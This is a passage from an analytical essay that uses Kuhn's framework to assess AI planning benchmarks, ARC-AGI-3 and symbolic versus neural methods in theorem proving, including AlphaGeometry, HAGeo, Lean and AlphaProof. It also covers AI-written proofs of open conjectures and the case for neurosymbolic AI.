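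The strongest recent models can also write out long solutions in a single answer. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested models on 400 puzzles in which numbered tiles slide around a 4 × 4 grid with one gap. The shortest solutions took between 10 and 60 moves, and the models had no tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle in all three attempts. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56 percent of the puzzles that needed up to 40 moves and 12 percent of those that needed more.

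The best models wasted moves. When the shortest solution took 40 moves, Astra typically used about 60 percent more. Cheng and Ling also chose boards with at least one shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, which excludes puzzles that require temporarily moving a tile away from its place. Still, the complaint used to be that models failed to finish long puzzles, and now it is that they finish them inefficiently.

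### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. The first two versions used static puzzles. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. A blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, two leading models that spring.

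The gap closed within the year. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it had written. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own set-up, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With that set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is more open-ended.

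### Puzzle or counterexample?

Kuhn wrote in 1962 that a problem normal scientists treat as a puzzle can look like a counterexample from another point of view. Most astronomers who followed Ptolemy treated the mismatches between his system and the observed planetary positions as puzzles, while Copernicus treated them as evidence against the system, and no one could tell from the observations alone which they were.

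Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, treats the failed tests as evidence against the paradigm, as Copernicus treated the failures of Ptolemaic astronomy. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) appeared in the magazine *Nautilus*, and he later told Leah Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes reliable symbolic reasoning as a persistent difficulty for large networks and argues for combining networks with symbolic methods. The argument for this reading is that similar failures kept appearing in new tests. A model that could solve problems with five blocks failed with twenty, and one that had the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi could not carry it out.

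Kambhampati's group claimed more specifically that language models cannot plan by approximate retrieval and should work with a separate program that checks their plans. In an earlier test, a model paired with such a program had solved 82 percent of a sample of Blocksworld tasks, while most models at the time solved fewer than half on their own.

The opposite reading is that these were ordinary puzzles, which later models solved. Scores rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks that nobody could have memorised, which supports this reading. Some of the failures were also due to mistakes in the tests, such as river crossings that were impossible to solve.

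To tell the readings apart, researchers need a test that one of them could fail. The critics would have to say in advance which tasks networks will keep failing and which improvements would count as a change of approach. Kambhampati's disguised tasks came close to meeting this requirement. If models depended on familiar words, they should have kept failing when the words meant nothing, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 245 tasks. The second reading would also gain support if a remedy developed for one kind of problem helped with others, and the training that made models better at reasoning seems to have helped across all eight kinds of planning task.

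Marcus's version is harder to test, because he counts some of the successes as successes for his own approach. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, a 2025 essay, he argued that the leading companies were quietly moving towards the methods he had recommended. Marcus (2026) wrote on social media that neurosymbolic AI "is saving deep learning from hitting the wall". If using symbolic tools is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then both a network's failures and its successes with tools count as support for his view. Corrêa and colleagues, and Cheng and Ling, avoided this problem by ruling out tools, and the best models still succeeded.

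Astra's notes in the ARC-AGI games are awkward for both symbolic and connectionist accounts of AI. The model wrote plans in a shorthand of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The shorthand is clearly symbolic, but nobody had supplied the notation or attached a logic engine. A follower of Newell and Simon could say that the network had become a symbol system, while a connectionist could say that it had learned to use symbols as people use pencil and paper.

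### Did the crisis arrive?

The predictions of crisis made in 2025 have not held up. The people who train networks responded to these failures by improving their training, their prompts and the tests, and did not come to doubt deep learning. Many of the doubts came from outside the field, in planning and cognitive science. Shojaee and colleagues are an exception because they work on neural networks, but they called for further research and did not propose a new approach. Sixteen months after their paper, models were solving long puzzles in a single answer without an error.

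The critics were right on the narrower point that making ordinary language models larger had done little for disguised planning tasks. GPT-4.1 still solved none of the 360. The large gains came with models trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. Anyone who had claimed in 2022 that training on more text would be enough was wrong. Marcus wrote in 2025 that his essay had been "bang on" about the slowing of pure language models, though he conceded that it had not anticipated how well OpenAI's Deep Research would work. But reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of a deep network, as all connectionist training does, so for the people who built these models it was a repair within the paradigm.

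### The six questions

1. *Is there a shared exemplar?* Developers of language models share the transformer and the methods for training it to reason. Planning researchers have their own exemplars in search programs such as Fast Downward. Some now work with both, and Kambhampati's combination of a language model and a plan checker is an attempt to join them.

2. *Do researchers still argue over foundations?* They argued about what counts as reasoning and whether a model that writes a program has solved the problem. For critics this affected what they built. For most developers it supplied another test to pass.

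3. *Do the rivals share standards of success?* They agree on whether a plan is valid, since a simple program can check it, and this allowed Corrêa and Seipp to see that their own planner had lost. They disagree about tools, cost and guarantees. A planner that never gives a wrong answer may be worth more to an airline than a model that solves a few more tasks.

4. *Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions?* Reducing errors on long tasks does. The River Crossing puzzle with six pairs is a reminder that somebody has to check that a solution exists.

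5. *How do researchers treat failures?* Supporters of deep learning blamed the test, the length of the answer or accumulated noise, and were partly right each time. Critics blamed the approach. When a model succeeded, some critics revised their view of what kind of system it was, as Kambhampati's group did openly with o1.

6. *What became of the losing side?* Classical planning continues as a specialty with its own competition, much as Kuhn's late work would suggest, and its programs remain the cheaper choice for problems that people can specify exactly. Relying on a language model alone would bring a Kuhn loss, because a planner can guarantee that its plan works and a language model cannot. Researchers can avoid the loss by running a checker on the model's answer.

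## Mathematical proof and the continuing use of symbolic methods

A symbolic program can check a mathematical proof in much the same way as it can check a plan written by a language model. Since 2024 several groups have built systems in which a network searches for a proof while a symbolic program does the deduction or the checking. Minsky had called for this kind of combination in 1990. By the end of 2026, networks were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematics is therefore a good field in which to see what symbolic methods are still useful for.

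### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry, a system from Google DeepMind, proves plane geometry theorems like those set for school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe its two parts in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. A symbolic engine applies a fixed list of rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. A language model then proposes a new point for the diagram, which the engine cannot do.

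Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine starts from AB = AC, finds no way to reach the angles and gets stuck.
2. The language model proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes with two new facts: BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD, which they share). They are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

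A harder problem takes more rounds. For one problem from the 2015 olympiad, AlphaGeometry needed three extra points.

The engine also does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. From *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, it can derive *a* + *c* = 2*b* and *a* + *c* = 2*d*, and therefore *b* = *d*. Students call this angle chasing when the letters stand for the directions of lines.

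AlphaGeometry is a neurosymbolic system, meaning that it joins a trained network to an explicit symbolic component. The network is a language model that was trained without human proofs, using examples produced by the symbolic engine. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. In about 9 million of the 100 million resulting theorems, the proof used a point that was not needed to state the theorem. These points served as the model's examples of useful additions to a diagram.

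### How much did the network contribute?

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems set since 2000. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with human-written rules of thumb for adding points, and 25 with the language model. They estimated that an average gold medallist would have solved about 26. GPT-4, asked to write whole proofs by itself, solved none.

These figures suggest that the network contributed seven more solved problems than human expertise did. Later work with older methods reduced that lead and then reversed it.

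Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, turns a diagram into equations. For the triangle above, put B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). The condition AB = AC becomes (*x* + 1)² + *y*² = (*x* − 1)² + *y*², which simplifies to 4*x* = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if *y*/(1 + *x*) = *y*/(1 − *x*), which simplifies to 2*xy* = 0. Since 2*xy* is 4*x* multiplied by *y*/2, it is zero whenever 4*x* is. The method needs no extra point, but for harder problems the equations can fill a computer's memory, and people can hardly follow the proof.

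Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved ten problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retested it and solved 15, all but one within five seconds on a laptop. AlphaGeometry had missed two of the 15. Sinha and colleagues thought purely traditional methods might eventually overtake AlphaGeometry.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, showed that HAGeo, a system with no neural network, could solve olympiad geometry problems at gold-medal level. HAGeo measures the diagram and searches for points with special properties, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. It then adds a few of these points and runs the engine again, up to 4,096 times. Even adding points at random solved 25 problems.

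| System | Where new points come from | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | Nowhere | 14 |
| Wu's method, second trial | None needed | 15 |
| Engine with older rules of thumb | Human expertise | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | Nowhere | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | A trained network | 25 |
| Faster engine with random points | Chance | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | A trained network | 27 |
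| HAGeo | Human expertise and chance | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several trained networks | 30 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the network, because HAGeo's engine runs about twenty times faster than AlphaGeometry's and so makes more attempts. Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems, most of them harder. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of these, random points 204 and HAGeo 263. But to fit their time limit, they let AlphaGeometry keep only 16 partial solutions at a time, while Trinh and colleagues had used 512. The results still show that much of AlphaGeometry's success came from its symbolic engine, and that 30 problems were too few to distinguish a trained network from luck.

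DeepMind improved both parts for the next version. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new system solved 42 of 50 problems covering all the IMO's geometry from 2000 to 2024. The original system had solved 27, and an average gold medallist would solve about 41. The new engine alone solved 16, so the networks made a large difference on this broader set, though Duan and colleagues did not run HAGeo on these problems. Six of the remaining problems involved inequalities or a variable number of points, which the system's language cannot express. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language-model agent that also relied on a symbolic engine. It solved 44 of the 50 after training on 13,000 examples, compared with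 about 300 million for AlphaGeometry2.

Duan and colleagues found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which no earlier step establishes. They suspect a programming error. A symbolic engine guarantees its results only if its code has no such errors, so mathematicians prefer to have a separate program check the finished proof.

### What Lean checks

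Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. The following three lines prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

```
example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The second introduces the assumption that P and Q are true and names it *h*. The third builds the conclusion from the right half of *h*, which gives Q, and the left half, which gives P. Lean turns these instructions into a complete logical argument, and a part of the program called the kernel checks every step. If someone wrote the two halves in the wrong order, Lean would report an error, because the first half must prove Q and would prove P instead.

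Users have to trust the kernel, but not the person or program that wrote the proof. They also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a carelessly written theorem may be true but say something different from what its author meant.

### How AlphaProof trains against Lean

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by trial and error.

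1. A network with 3 billion weights learns from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean.
2. A language model translates about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations are inaccurate, but an inaccurate translation is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.
3. For each statement, the network suggests the next line of a proof and estimates how many more are needed. A search program follows the most promising suggestions.
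4. Lean checks each line. The network then trains on the attempts that ended in a proof or a disproof, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaProof loses a point for each line of a proof, so training favors short proofs. For a very hard problem, it generates millions of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before returning to the original.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean for the systems, and AlphaProof took two to three days for each of its three solutions, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

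Lean guaranteed that the finished proofs were correct and supplied millions of reliable correctness checks for the network to learn from. Without such a checker, a developer who rewards proofs that look right may train a network to write convincing but incorrect proofs.

### Gold medals without a checker, and theorems with one

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit and without Lean, and people graded them. Hubert and colleagues' paper on AlphaProof, published that November, still says that the olympiad was beyond the reach of language models.

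These results weaken the argument that networks need a formal system to reason well. In February 2025, *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025) reported that many researchers still expected the best results to come from combining neural and symbolic methods. Five months later, two networks working alone had beaten the combined system's score. But olympiad problems are well suited to human grading, because the answers are known, the proofs are short, and experienced judges are available.

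In research, however, a new proof may be long, and few people may be able to judge it. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described how GPT-5 had helped with a proof after several wrong attempts. He added that the model almost certainly could not write a whole research paper by itself (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, AI systems were settling some of the main open problems in his field.

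The permanent is a number computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Both are sums of products with plus or minus signs, and the number of products grows very quickly with the size of the table. Mathematicians have a fast way to compute the determinant, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast way exists for the permanent. His conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture.

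On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that Valiant was right, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026) gives the details in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof implies that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least about *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)) additions and multiplications, where *c* is a fixed number. The exponent keeps growing with the size of the table, so the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's result is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. Both proofs come with Lean versions. The next day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, also with a Lean version. The conjecture held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape, even in many dimensions. Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes the disproof in *The poly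 Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

A Lean version of a proof lets mathematicians rely on the theorem before they understand the proof, which may take much longer. In autumn 2026 OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that when some assignment of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations in a system, it is still hard to find one that satisfies even 1 percent. This proof has a Lean version too. But in *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson posted the abstract for computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz's talk on the proof, which describes OpenAI's write-up as not especially readable for mathematicians.

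### Three uses of symbols

People who argue about the future of symbolic AI often mean different things by it, and the evidence for each is different.

- *A theory of thought.* People write down the rules by which a mind works, as Newell and Simon hoped to do.
- *Tools and checkers.* A network makes the guesses, and a symbolic program such as Lean works out their consequences or tests them.
- *Learned structure.* A network develops something like symbols or rules inside itself as it trains.

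The evidence that symbolic methods remain in use is strongest for their role as tools and checkers. AlphaGeometry depends on its symbolic engine, AlphaProof could not have trained in the same way without Lean, and companies whose networks can write proofs unaided still publish Lean versions of them.

There is little support for the idea that hand-built symbolic systems explain how people think. Even the geometry programs, which contain a lot of human knowledge, do not work as people do. Trinh and colleagues note that the steps in AlphaGeometry's proofs are much more elementary than those a person would use. People also do not solve olympiad problems in their heads by Wu's method.

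Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument against hand-built knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods using more computing power eventually work best. He said researchers keep building what they know about a subject into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first but later holds back progress. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

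Sutton named learning and search as the two general methods that keep improving with more computing power. Search is one of the oldest techniques of symbolic AI, so his lesson counts against programming human ways of thinking into a system, not against all symbolic methods. AlphaProof fits this lesson well because its network finds its own strategies, while people supply only the rules of logic and a library of definitions and theorems.

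HAGeo fits Sutton's argument less well. Adding points according to its human hints solved 59 more of the 409 geometry problems than adding them at random. With four times as many attempts, the gap grew to 69, so extra computing power had not made the hints less useful. Sutton could reply that it eventually will, but he set no date, so no result of this kind could refute him, a weakness his argument shares with Lakatos's account of science.

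Learned structure is harder to assess. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) argue that many ordinary networks already contain logic. For example, a network that must put each picture in exactly one category has the rule "if it is a cat, it is not a dog" built into its last layer. Mathematicians have also proved that a certain kind of transformer can express exactly what a particular extension of first-order logic can. But d'Avila Garcez and Odense admit that one can trivially find any set of rules in any network if one is free to choose what its activity stands for. A claim that a network has learned a rule therefore needs an experiment that changes the supposed symbol and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The experiments on "a" and "an" did this, and Astra's shorthand notes in the ARC-AGI games are suggestive, but both cover only a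 small part of what networks do.

### The neurosymbolic case

Neurosymbolic researchers want to do more than attach a checker to a finished network. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, give the example of an alarm that should go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network watches a video and estimates the probability of a burglary, and another reads a seismic sensor and estimates the probability of an earthquake. Suppose the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4. A logical layer adds up the three cases in which the alarm should sound:

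- burglary and earthquake: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- burglary only: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- earthquake only: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The total is 0.76, the same figure that MYCIN's formula gives for two rules of strength 0.6 and 0.4. MYCIN's numbers came from experts, but these come from trained networks. If the alarm turns out to be wrong, the program can pass the error back through the logic to adjust both networks, even without information about which one was wrong.

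A designer can also use the same rule as a penalty during training. A third network then predicts the alarm directly and is penalized whenever its prediction conflicts with the outputs of the other two. This is often easier to compute but, unlike the logical layer, doesn't guarantee that the finished system will follow the rule.

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, make the general case. Language models were still making things up four years after ChatGPT appeared, and a hospital or an aircraft maker needs assurances that a network alone cannot give. Combined systems can offer such assurances, learn from fewer examples and accept knowledge that people already have. Chiatti and colleagues argue that neurosymbolic AI is no niche, because AlphaGo, AlphaProof and language models that call other programs all belong to it. (They also say that AlphaGeometry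 writes its proofs in Lean. It uses a language of its own, so its faulty proof did not have to pass Lean's kernel.)

The need for assurances is a good argument, but the claim to so many successful systems is weaker. Chiatti and colleagues allow the symbolic component to be any computer program, and they count convolutional networks as making implicit use of knowledge. By that standard, almost every modern system is neurosymbolic, so the successes are weak evidence about whether researchers should add more logic. Hubert and colleagues present AlphaProof as a reinforcement-learning agent, a successor to the programs that learned chess and Go.

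Derkinderen and colleagues write that the field "is fragmented", with numerous systems whose similarities and differences are poorly understood. They contrast this with deep learning, where shared software helped to create shared concepts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) had three systems learn to add handwritten digits. Each system needed the same simple knowledge written in a different way. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the lack of common libraries makes the field less influential. The field resembles Kuhn's picture of electrical research before Franklin, in that it has almost as many systems as groups working on them.

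### Defeated paradigm, separate specialty or remedy?

In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, writes that the rise of neural networks "felt like an existential threat" to people who had spent their lives on symbolic methods. They had seen networks take over the study of language, vision and human thought. Carnegie Mellon was Simon's university, yet Avigad could not find the word "logic" anywhere on its web pages about AI.

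Symbolic AI never had one exemplar that all its researchers shared, so there was no single paradigm to defeat. The plan to build a mind out of hand-written rules was defeated, and most people who now study language or vision with computers train neural networks. But in Kuhn's account, supporters of a defeated paradigm convert or leave the profession, and people who work on proof assistants have done neither.

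Kuhn's later idea of a separate specialty better describes symbolic work on proof and verification. This work did not depend on whether symbolic or connectionist researchers were winning the argument about intelligence. Herbert Gelernter was already working on a geometry-proving program in 1959, and researchers have improved such programs ever since, with their own methods and test problems. Others used proof assistants to check the four-colour theorem and to build CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof that it translates C programs correctly. Chip designers use symbolic solvers to look for errors in circuits.

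This description treats the specialty as separate, which it no longer is. Kuhn thought that differences in language keep specialties apart, and for decades few deep learning researchers could read formal proofs, but they now build networks that write them. AlphaProof's developers added definitions and theorems to Lean's public library, Mathlib, and Avigad remarks that he and his colleagues can "ride the AI wave, at least for now".

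One can also see symbolic methods as a remedy for a Kuhn loss. When researchers replaced rules with networks, they gave up the ability to guarantee a result and to explain it. Lean restores the guarantee completely, but only for claims that someone can state exactly. It proves nothing about the network itself, and it cannot help with a request such as "recommend a treatment for this patient", which has no exact specification.

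Lean helps much less with explanation. Anyone can follow a checked proof line by line, but this may not reveal the idea behind it, as the Unique Games proof shows. Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma, an intermediate result used to prove the theorem. By contrast, a doctor using MYCIN could type WHY and at least learn which goal the program's question served.

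Avigad thinks explanation matters more than checking. He imagines a mayor who asks ChatGPT to design a bridge. Engineers can check the calculations, but the town also has to decide what it wants from the bridge, how to weigh traffic against the environment, and who should bear the costs. To deliberate about these questions, people need shared concepts, and mathematics supplies many of them. If he is right, a correct proof that nobody understands gives people only part of what they want from mathematics.

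### The six questions

1. *Is there a shared exemplar?* For finding proofs, there is a good candidate. AlphaGeometry's loop of guessing and deducing gave other groups a solved problem to build on, including those who replaced the network with something else. Neurosymbolic AI as a whole has none, as its own researchers say.

2. *Do researchers still argue over foundations?* They argue about whether reasoning requires explicit symbols, and in 2024 this still affected what they built. DeepMind used formal languages for one olympiad and plain English for the next. People who design neurosymbolic systems continue to disagree about which logic to use and where to put it.

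3. *Do the rivals share standards of success?* On correctness they agree more fully than in any earlier episode, because Lean applies the same test to a proof by a person, a network or a search program. They do not agree on how much it matters whether people can understand the proof.

4. *Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions?* Olympiad problems do, since somebody has solved each of them before the competition. An open conjecture comes with no such assurance and may even be false, as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was. Making an engine faster or translating statements into Lean is ordinary puzzle-solving.

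5. *How do researchers treat failures?* They repair the part that failed. When AlphaGeometry could not express a problem, DeepMind extended its language, and when its engine was slow, they rewrote it. Duan and colleagues put the faulty proof down to a likely programming mistake and had an olympiad gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand.

6. *What became of the losing side?* Its general theory of intelligence has few followers, while its tools have more users than before. Some of its members continue in specialties such as verification, and others now work with the people who displaced them. Neither Kuhn's conversion nor Lakatos's comeback quite describes this, because researchers in deep learning took over the symbolic school's instruments without taking over its account of the mind.
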